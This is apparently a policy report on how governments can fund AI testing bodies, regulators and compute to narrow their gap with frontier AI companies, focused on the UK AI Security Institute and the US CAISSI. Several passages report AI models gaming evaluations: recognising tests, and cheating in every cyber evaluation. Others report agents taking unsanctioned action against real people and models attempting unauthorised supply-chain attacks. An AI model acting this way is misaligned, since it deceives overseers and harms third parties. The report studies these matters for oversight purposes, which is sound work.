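# Public investment options for reducing the power asymmetry between governments and large AI companies

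## The gap between governments and AI companies, and what public money can buy

A handful of companies, which policy writers call frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They know more about their models than any government does, and they have far more computing power, money and technical staff. In recent years several governments have tried to narrow this gap by funding laboratories that test models, technical staff for regulators, supercomputers for researchers and, in at least one case, a public language model.

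In the United States, earlier strategic technologies began in government. Government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the development of nuclear technology, and the early internet grew out of research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Private companies, however, have led AI since the rise of deep learning. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, calls the result "a public problem in private hands" because the state has the duty to protect national security, while the companies have most of the technical expertise.

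### Two gaps

The knowledge gap is what developers know about their models, plans and incidents that governments do not. The resource gap is the difference in computing power, money and skilled staff. A government can close one gap without narrowing the other, though the two are easily confused because the same companies are ahead on both.

A regulator with fifty good engineers and the right to examine a model before its release can find out whether the model helps a novice with a dangerous pathogen and how often its safeguards fail, even if the regulator cannot build anything comparable. Similarly, the US Federal Aviation Administration oversees the safety of airliners without building any. A ministry that buys a supercomputer and trains a respectable model on it will learn a good deal about how such models work, but nothing about the model a company finished last week and has not released,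 or about that company's latest security incident.

Egan and colleagues point out that the US government has information and expertise on nuclear, biological and cyber threats that no AI company has. Since early 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, to assess its models for nuclear risks, which neither could do well alone.

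The gaps overlap in staffing. To examine a model properly, a government needs people with nearly the skills to build it, and some computers to run it on. Without them, it can have every legal right to information and still be unable to understand what it receives.

### How large the resource gap is

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reported about $17 billion for the same quarter. The figures are not strictly comparable because Anthropic's total includes what cloud companies sell on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such deals (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026).

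Both companies spend more than they earn. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion, which puts its spending near $21 billion. Anthropic had operating expenses of $17.5 billion and a much smaller loss of $567 million. Anthropic's figures come from its filing for its stock-market listing, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The company has also committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, most of it on compute and infrastructure. Compute is the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers need to train, run and test AI models.

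The research group Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold. States own very little of this capacity. Private firms own almost 94 percent of the compute in the United States, according to Egan and colleagues, and the United States has about three-quarters of the world's total. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71 percent of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

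The largest AI data centre in the world is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* research puts a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. A previous record holder, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, has computing power equal to roughly 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and a capital cost of about $35 billion. By comparison, the chipmaker Broadcom shipped TPUs, Google's line of AI chips, equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page.

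Anthropic's compensation costs average $106,920 per employee per month, or close to $1.3 million a year, according to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). The average covers the whole company, so it is a rough guide to what engineers cost, and leading researchers can cost far more.

OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter (2,208 hours) averaged about $4.5 million an hour. A public testing body's annual budget of $10 million would equal a little over two hours of that revenue, or about one hour of OpenAI's spending.

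A public testing body with far less money than OpenAI is not necessarily hopelessly outmatched, because OpenAI spends its money on building models and serving customers, and a tester has to do neither. Running a model costs far less than training one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a cluster of only a few. A tester with access to a finished model has to pay only for the chips to run it.

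The cost of testing is not trivial, though, and testing is getting harder. *Acceleration is not a strategy* (Powell and Jung, 2026), a paper from the British think tank IPPR, cites findings by the UK's state testing laboratory that standard test set-ups can now underestimate what a model can do, and that larger test budgets reveal higher success rates. It also notes that models can sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour. A thorough evaluation (a structured test of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards) therefore needs more computing time and ingenuity than it did a few years ago.

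Wages are a more telling comparison for a testing body, because it recruits from the same small pool of people as the developers. At Anthropic's average cost per employee, $10 million pays for just under eight people for a year. A public body can offer more purpose but less money, which some people will accept, but the companies' wealth still makes it harder for the state to hire the people it needs to learn about AI.

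### The case for paying to measure AI

The argument for spending public money on the knowledge gap predates ChatGPT. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments build a standing capacity to measure what AI systems can do and what effects they have. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark was at Anthropic, part of the industry that governments would monitor.

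They argue that governments manage inflation, road traffic and epidemics with regular statistics but manage AI by consulting experts now and then, which is too slow and haphazard. They distinguish measurement, which means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about a question such as how well a system performs a task, from monitoring, which means repeating the measurement over time so that officials notice change.

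Whittlestone and Clark's main example is face recognition. In 2018 a research project named Gender Shades found that commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and other companies performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. A year later the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found significant differences in performance between demographic groups. Both studies measured performance at one point in time, but Whittlestone and Clark wanted a continuous stream of such results. They valued the information itself, and also its influence on companies, which have a reason to compete on fairness or robustness if a government publishes a ranking of their systems.

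They thought governments should do the central work themselves. In-house staff would fit their results to actual policy decisions, build skills that other departments could draw on, and make the state less dependent on outside suppliers. Universities and contractors could do much of the rest, as long as officials set the objectives and kept the core data and tools. They most feared that a measurement body would have no connection to policymakers and produce good numbers that nobody used. To avoid this, they proposed starting with small pilot projects, each answering a question that a department had already asked.

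Whittlestone and Clark wanted officials to test what a standard customer could buy, not to seek privileged access to company information. That limit matters more now than it did in 2021, because much of the present knowledge gap concerns things that are not for sale, such as unreleased models and internal forecasts. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic listed among the risk factors in an amended filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a threshold in the company's safety framework (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). No customer could have established this by testing the product. To learn such things, a government needs either the company's consent, for example to pre-deployment access (permission to test a model before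 its public release), or a power given by law to demand documents or impose fines, and a larger budget provides neither.

### What has happened since 2021

Whittlestone and Clark predicted three harms if governments ignored their advice:

- Companies would deploy AI that imposed costs on other people, and governments would lack the tools to respond.
- The information gap would widen, products would take policymakers by surprise, and hurried, imprecise laws would follow.
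- Private interests would fill the gap with measurement schemes that served narrow commercial aims.

Governments took some of the advice. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the EU founded its AI Office two months later. The forecast was about what would happen if governments did nothing, so nobody can test it directly, but something resembling each predicted harm has appeared.

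The harms to other people are the easiest to document. Egan and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which Anthropic described criminals and others, some with few technical skills, using AI models for sophisticated cyberattacks. They also cite Microsoft researchers who showed in October 2025 that AI protein-design tools could rework dangerous toxins so that DNA-synthesis companies' screening software missed them. Microsoft then developed patches with industry and government, but some were still incomplete a month later. Some means of responding therefore existed, but a company found the problem, not a government.

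The record of voluntary disclosure is poor. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google agreed to report publicly on what its systems could do and on outsiders' role in assessing their risks. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro the following year, it published a brief summary three weeks after the launch and a fuller safety evaluation more than a month after the launch. Commentators counted up to 700 AI-related bills in US states in 2024, which could suggest hurried lawmaking, although critics say the count defines "AI-related" very loosely. California's 2025 law on frontier models does not fit the prediction of hurried lawmaking well, since even a former White House technology official called it a victory for "sane, reasonable voices". The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024, and by November 2025 the European Commission was already moving to ease it. This could be the correction of an imprecise law,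 but Powell and Jung read it as a shift in priorities from governing AI to growing the AI sector, and their timeline of British policy shows the same shift.

There is less evidence on private measurement schemes. The five leading US developers have each published a framework for handling the risks of their own models, but none of these frameworks is binding. This is close to what Whittlestone and Clark warned about, an industry left to "mark their own work". Still, OpenAI and Anthropic have both added costly safeguards against biological misuse because their frameworks called for them, so the frameworks do not necessarily serve only commercial interests.

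### Whether delay is costly

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, thinks governments may run out of time to close the knowledge gap. *The Closing Window* describes how they could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI if they decide they must. AI chips could spread too widely for anyone to track. Better methods could reduce the compute needed for training so much that limits on large training runs stop working; estimates of the yearly fall in compute for a given capability range from threefold to sixtyfold. A company could train a catastrophically dangerous model, after which nobody could prove to a rival state that every copy was gone. Restraint could also become politically impossible, partly because AI companies grow rich enough to block it, perhaps using their own AI systems to persuade people.

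Barnett classes company influence as reversible, unlike progress in training methods or the creation of a dangerous model, which are almost impossible to undo. If that is right, the companies' power matters chiefly because it can delay a government until it is too late to prevent a change that is nearly irreversible. Barnett also argues that nobody can say when it will be too late, and recommends acting early. The proposed measures are compulsory reports on capabilities, incidents and chip stocks, protection for whistleblowers, and possibly outside audits and inspectors stationed permanently inside the companies, on the model of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

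The argument's weak point is its lack of thresholds. Not knowing where the point of no return lies is a reason to act early, but it also means nobody can show that the point is near. The case therefore depends on early action being cheap, which it probably is for reporting duties and a few dozen inspectors. Barnett's fuller regime, with limits on training and international inspection of data centres, would cost much more, and a government that doubts the catastrophe will happen has little reason to prepare for it.

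### Build, oversee, or leave it to law and markets

People who agree that the asymmetry is a problem disagree about whether oversight is the right thing to buy.

Some would rather spend on alternatives. In Project Syndicate in February 2025, the economists Mazzucato and Valletti urged governments to foster a decentralised innovation ecosystem that serves the public good. Powell and Jung want public support for open-source AI, small models that run on local devices and specialised scientific systems. They warn that a state which backs only frontier models strengthens the few companies able to train them. Where a state cannot compete at the frontier, they see merit in its being a "fast follower" that waits to see what proves valuable and then makes its own version cheaply. The reasoning is that a government which depends on a company for essential technology cannot bargain hard with it, however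 well informed it is. But a public model some way behind the frontier reveals little about frontier systems, which are the ones that worry security officials.

That worry is why Egan and colleagues put oversight first. Dangerous capabilities tend to appear in the most advanced models, which only a few companies build, and competition pushes those companies to disclose less as the stakes rise. On this view, the state should pay for the capacity to monitor these models. This is a narrower goal than building its own, and it doesn't reduce the companies' wealth or market position.

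A third group would rely on law and markets. Competition law can break up or constrain concentrated power without the state running its own computers, and Britain and the EU already have strong statutes. Powell and Jung, who favour this alongside public investment, think political will is lacking. The British government replaced the chair of its competition authority with a former Amazon executive, and the head of the inquiry into cloud computing resigned over the slow pace. Others distrust the regulation itself. Egan and colleagues want more oversight, but they include a case study of Europe as a warning. They cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that the AI Act alone could cut the productivity gains from AI by 15 percent, and they argue that compliance burdens fall hardest on small firms, which would put the largest companies further ahead. They concede that regulation alone does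 not decide who succeeds in technology, and Europe's weakness in AI surely has other causes too.

Law is only a partial alternative to public spending. A competition authority must hire economists and engineers before it can use its powers, and disclosure rules achieve little if no official can judge what companies disclose. The main dispute is over where to spend the next $10 million or the next $1 billion.

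### The options, and five questions to ask of them

The main options differ in which gap they address. The table sets them beside eight actual cases.

| What the state pays for | Gap it mainly narrows | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| A testing body that evaluates models | Knowledge | UK AI Security Institute; CAISSI, the testing centre in the US Commerce Department, which in 2025 was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
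| Staff for a regulator with statutory powers | Knowledge | EU AI Office |
| Independent auditors, who belong to neither company nor government and check developers' claims | Knowledge | Paid outside auditors of frontier developers |
| A scheme to hire technical people into government | Resources (staff), and through them knowledge | US Tech Force |
| Public compute: computing power that the state owns, pays for or allocates for public purposes | Resources | US National AI Research Resource; state supercomputers in the UK and the EU |
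| A public model | Resources | Apertus |

Five questions make it possible to compare programmes as different as a laboratory and a language model.

1. What did it cost? The sum means little beside a company's revenue, for the reasons above. The useful comparison is with the task: what it takes to test a model, staff an inspectorate or train a system of a given size.

2. Which gap does it narrow, and what could the state learn or do afterwards that it could not before? A programme can spend its whole budget competently and leave officials no better informed about the frontier.

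3. How far does it depend on the goodwill of companies? Access that a developer grants it can also withdraw. Egan and colleagues expect voluntary arrangements to weaken as capabilities grow, because each honest disclosure may then oblige a company to add expensive safeguards or delay a release in the middle of a race.

4. How independent is it of politics and of the industry? One danger is capture, the state in which an oversight body comes to serve the companies it oversees. It can happen without corruption, for instance when a body's staff expect their next job to be at a developer. The opposite danger is a minister who wants a particular finding.

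5. Does it last? Whittlestone and Clark preferred government functions with a legal mandate to projects at think tanks and companies, which can be short-lived. Government bodies can change quickly too: in February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and by that June the AI bill that ministers had proposed a year earlier had slipped out of the parliamentary session.

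## The UK AI Security Institute: a state laboratory that tests models

Britain's AI Security Institute is a government laboratory that tests the most capable AI models, often before the public can use them. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no legal power over any developer, so it depends on companies to share their models voluntarily.

### From taskforce to institute

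The institute grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 with £100 million. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. According to its blog, 23 researchers joined between October 2023 and February 2024, and pre-deployment testing began in the same months. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to the developers. It also agreed to test models jointly with its American counterpart. In late 2024 the two published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

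By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute listed more than 100 technical staff. Several of its leaders came from the companies it tests. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and has also been the Prime Minister's AI adviser. The chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor.

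The institute has outlasted a change of governing party in 2024 and a change of prime minister in July 2026, but it has little legal protection. It is a directorate of the science department, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, so ministers can reorganise it when they like.

### Budget and pay

DSIT (2025), the science department's research budget, gives the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and then £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, a total of £240 million for the last four years. According to a footnote, the money is meant "to maintain current operations". In cash terms this is a cut of 9 percent followed by a freeze, and inflation will further reduce the budget's real value. The department calls its figures a guide and can move money between years. For comparison, it planned to spend £131 million on the National Measurement System and £327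 million on the Met Office, the national weather service, in 2026/27.

At the October 2026 exchange rate, £60 million is about $80 million. OpenAI took in that much every 18 hours in the third quarter. At Anthropic's average cost per employee, almost $1.3 million, it would pay for about 63 people for a year. The institute employs more than 100 technical people, as well as policy and operations teams. Even if the whole £60 million went to 100 technical staff, that would be only £600,000 each, or about $800,000. Actual pay has to be far lower, because the budget covers everything else the institute does. The work itself presumably helps it recruit, since its researchers can examine models from several rival companies, which few people inside any one of those companies can do.

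The institute has other resources too, including priority access to the state's supercomputers. It is also mobilising more than £15 million in research grants.

In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, to pay for testing new systems, research and technical standards. The entry does not say which years the money covers. If it covers the four years to 2029/30, it adds £30 million a year and raises the annual budget by half, to £90 million. If it starts in 2027/28 and runs for three years, the budget rises to £100 million. Even the higher figure would equal only about 30 hours of OpenAI's revenue, but the increase would end the freeze. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the decision to security breaches earlier in the year that involved models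 from OpenAI and Anthropic during testing.

The same package put £165 million into protection against biological threats, £70 million into a centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million into AI-assisted cyber defence. Of the biological money, £100 million is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will also receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the companies may contribute twice as much as the state. Although the credits don't go to the institute, they leave the government owing a favour to two developers whose models the institute has to judge.

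### How a test works

The institute tests models under agreements with the companies that develop them. In September 2025 it called its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "ongoing voluntary collaborations". That December it signed a research memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind, extending an existing partnership. In May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Agreements of this kind set out what each side intends to do, but they do not give the institute a right to access any particular model.

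The company then supplies a checkpoint, a saved version of the model. Anthropic gave the institute two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, and the institute based its initial evaluation on the older one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested, and the developer chooses that version.

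To evaluate a model, staff run it in a closed computing environment using Inspect, software that the institute wrote and released for free in 2024. The cyber tests, for example, come in two sets. The first is short exercises in which the model has to find a flaw in a program or break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They range from puzzles for a technical person with little security knowledge to problems for an expert with ten years' experience. The second is cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model must work its way through. One range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

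The model makes several attempts at each task, within a limit on how much text it may process. Staff also have to check how it succeeded, because a raw score can be misleading. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Separate teams try to break a model's safeguards or examine whether it acts against its users' intentions. In 2025, for example, they examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for such behaviour.

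A state laboratory that studies dangerous capabilities has to pay for containment as well as for testers, because the work carries its own risks. The institute reported that during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October it published an analysis of why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install). It also tightened the security of its test environment.

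The institute shares its findings first with the model's developer, which can act on them before release, and with ministers, officials and allied governments. It says that working closely with companies lets it support their safety decisions. It publishes only some of its findings, including its main cyber results for Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and some results stay internal for a long time. It also keeps many of its test tasks private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

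### Persuasion

The institute's largest published experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), examined what makes a chatbot good at changing people's minds about politics. The team came from the institute and several universities, and *Science* published the study in December 2025.

The researchers recruited 76,977 British adults for three experiments, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statements again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. They measured persuasion as the difference in average final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

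GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41 percent more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word text, and more than a third of the chats' effect remained a month later. Model size mattered less than many people had feared. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 1.6 percentage points, while two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size and differed only in OpenAI's later training were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

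The most effective instruction was to use plenty of facts and evidence. It raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, but it also made the models less accurate. With that instruction, 62 percent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

The most important result for governments is that a small model anyone can download can be made at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues paired Llama 3.1 8B with a second model that chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, which raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9. A government that supervised only the largest developers would miss this kind of modification.

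The participants were paid to take a survey, and it is unclear how many people would choose to argue about politics with a chatbot for nine minutes. The researchers could download or rent the models they used and did not need secret access, so the study was close to the public measurement that Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021. The state contributed the money and staff for a study of this size, on a question that the companies have little commercial reason to investigate in public.

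### How far open-weight models lag

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. After releasing one, a developer cannot withdraw the copies or stop users from removing the safeguards. When a closed model reaches some level of hacking skill, defenders therefore have until an open-weight model matches it to prepare.

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months. Internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months.

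The institute tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 of the short cyber exercises, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The gap was wider on the longer simulated attacks. On one of these, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, when averaged over ten runs.

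The open-weight models were also cheaper. A long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards hardly hindered the testing. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers simply asked again.

The estimate is based on two models and one type of skill, and the ranges had no active defenders. It also came before anyone could know whether open-weight developers would match the large jump in cyber skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The institute and its American counterpart later tested another open-weight model, Kimi K3, and found it behind the leading closed American models. The lag may have been shrinking, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

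Still, this knowledge is useful to a government, and a developer would not be the ideal source for it, because companies that sell closed models have an interest in how dangerous their open-weight rivals appear.

### Why measured ability depends on the tester's budget

A model works on a long task by reading and writing tokens, which are short pieces of text. Each token uses computing power and costs money, so testers limit how many a model can use. For years the exact limit made little difference, because models got stuck early and extra tokens didn't help them.

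The institute has since raised its limit on how many tokens a model can use per task. It reported the results in *More compute, more capability*, a briefing that MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) dates to 3 July 2026. Its main measure was the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled human. On the short cyber exercises, the best models had a time horizon of about 2 hours when they could use 2.5 million tokens per task. When the institute paid for up to 50 million tokens and changed nothing else, the same models had a time horizon of about 14 hours.

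A low token limit makes models look less capable than they are. The number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would need, so the limit cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have wrongly concluded that no existing model could carry out the whole attack.

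Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget than older ones, so tests with a fixed limit understate models' abilities more with each generation. Using the limit of 2.5 million tokens, the institute had estimated that time horizons on its cyber tasks were doubling every 4.7 months. Among models released over the past year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens. A government with a low testing budget would underestimate both the danger and how fast it is growing.

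Larger computing budgets raise models' scores more in some subjects than in others. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger computing budgets than published tests normally allow. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on both difficult mathematics and a broad set of expert questions, but by only 0.3 points on medical conversations. The mathematics result is uncertain, since it comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. In some tasks, including hacking, a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see whether it works. The institute suggests that extra computing power helps most in such tasks.

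### What an evaluation costs

Individual runs are cheap, but a full evaluation requires hundreds of them. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which the AI Security Institute wrote with the security company Irregular, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation as five runs on each of 107 tasks, or 535 runs. At $10 each, these would cost a little over $5,000 per model, a trivial amount for a body with a budget of £60 million.

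The cost will not stay trivial if models keep improving at the present rate. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, and the tokens needed grow in proportion to task length, a tester needs nearly six times as many tokens each year to give a model a fair attempt at the hardest tasks. On one Epoch AI test, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. At the price of Claude Opus 4.6, a billion tokens cost about $850, and 535 runs of that length would cost about $455,000. Testing ten models a year for cyber skills alone would then take more than 5 percent of the institute's basic budget.

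Success rates also rise slowly with spending. The institute found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain costs twice as much as the one before. Testers cannot settle for a rough figure, because the last few points may matter most. The institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. That difference could determine whether the model seems safe to release or needs stronger safeguards.

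Several things can reduce the cost of testing. The price of a token tends to fall, and newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens. The institute has released a tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* found that 20 runs of only 1 million tokens each were enough to tell one model generation from the next. But cheap tests are poor at predicting which new tasks a new model will be able to do, which is what security officials most need to know.

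People also have to design the harder tests, and experts have to build each cyber range. As models complete the existing ranges, the institute has to pay for longer and more realistic ones. A flat budget "to maintain current operations" therefore buys less knowledge each year, even before inflation. The £120 million announced in October 2026 makes more sense as money for keeping up with the models than as an expansion.

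### The letter of 29 November 2026

A four-page letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, is the clearest sign that the institute's work reaches decision-makers, as Whittlestone and Clark hoped such work would. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated Sunday 29 November, as the institute's directors. Burnham read from it to a committee of MPs the next day, and the government published it that afternoon.

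Its central judgement was that AI systems could improve "faster than the ability to oversee and control them" if development continued on its current course. The directors said they believed this but remained "highly uncertain". They reported that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. They could not say how far this would go, or whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement. They added that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and may not be adequate for much more capable systems.

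Burnham went a little further. He told the committee that the prospect of AI improving itself without people "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to the transcript Byrne (2026) published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributed that phrase to the letter, but in the transcript the words are the Prime Minister's own.

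Burnham then set out four principles, which he wants to turn into an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027:

1. Control: AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Transparency: developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent verification: outside experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, possibly from inside the companies.
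4. AI for good: developers build AI for uses such as science and medicine, and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and he offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

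The letter was one of several causes. Burnham told MPs that he was responding to conversations with the heads of AI companies, some of whom had said that intervention was needed. A parliamentary committee had proposed similar principles two weeks earlier. There had also been a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, in which the attackers appeared to have used AI. But the institute gave the Prime Minister a judgement from inside government, which he could quote without relying on a company's claims.

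Some of the evidence behind that judgement came from the companies. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute cited two company estimates. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares, and Anthropic estimated that AI led 26 percent of its research and development. The institute can test a model on a cyber range, but it has no comparable way to measure how fast research is moving inside a private company. The government therefore still depends on what developers choose to disclose about the most worrying question in the letter.

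### Can a body without powers do the job?

The main criticism of the institute is that it relies on companies' cooperation. It cannot demand a model or a document, or delay a release if it finds a serious danger. A company could give it an early version of a model, restrict the time for testing, or stop cooperating. In October 2026, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. At the hearing in November, the MP Liam Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. He asked whether the companies would accept the new principles. Burnham replied that he had been talking to them directly, and that some of them were worried too. His government's announcement "asked" the companies to be transparent but did not require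 it.

The usual reply is that companies give the institute more access because it is not a regulator. A developer can show it a weakness and get expert help at little risk, whereas a regulator may impose a fine. There is some evidence for this, since companies have given the institute early checkpoints and let it attack the systems they use internally to monitor their own models. No customer could buy that kind of access, and a company under investigation would probably offer it reluctantly, after taking legal advice.

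This evidence covers only the access that companies agreed to give. Outsiders cannot count the models that companies never offered or the questions they declined to answer. Companies may also have other motives for cooperating. They get skilled testing, they can tell customers that a government has examined their product, and they can point to the arrangement when someone proposes a law. If that last motive is important, companies cooperate partly because legislation is possible, and they might cooperate less if they became confident that none was coming.

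Dependence on developers' goodwill could also make the institute timid, especially since many of its leaders used to work for them. Its published record suggests otherwise. In February 2026 it described an automated method for defeating the best-defended AI systems. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A laboratory captured by the industry would be reluctant to publish such findings, although outsiders cannot know what the institute left out.

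The reply is therefore fairly convincing about knowledge. For about £60 million a year, the British government learns things about unreleased models that it could not learn as a customer, and it has enough skilled people to understand them. The critics are right about control. If the institute found that a model was too dangerous to release and the developer disagreed, ministers would have only persuasion and publicity. The institute can test open-weight models without anyone's permission once they are released, but by then everyone else can download them too.

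Britain could keep the institute as it is and give a separate regulator the power to compel access, a power the EU already has. That would work only if the institute did not share its findings with the regulator, because otherwise companies would have the same reason to be guarded with both. But it would be hard to defend a government that knew of a serious danger and did not tell its own regulator.

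## The US testing centre CAISSI: a similar task on a small budget

CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute. It tests advanced AI models for the US government on about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department agency that ran the face recognition tests of 2019. Like the British institute, it relies on voluntary agreements with developers, and no statute establishes it. Between April and July 2026 it lost two directors, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its results.

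### Three names

The Biden administration set up the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow government guidelines on testing. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and put more emphasis on national security and foreign AI. A month later the administration's AI Action Plan recommended a long list of tasks for it, from testing models for weapons risks to shaping international standards. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out in its study of the centre's budget that these are only recommendations.

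According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an executive order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The centre therefore received its third name, CAISSI, by mid-October. A bill in the House of Representatives would rename it again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, although one clause of the bill still uses its second name.

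Despite its change of name, the centre was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden, two people familiar with it told Transformer for the July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on alignment, which means getting models to behave as their developers intend.

### Why the budget is $10 million or $15 million

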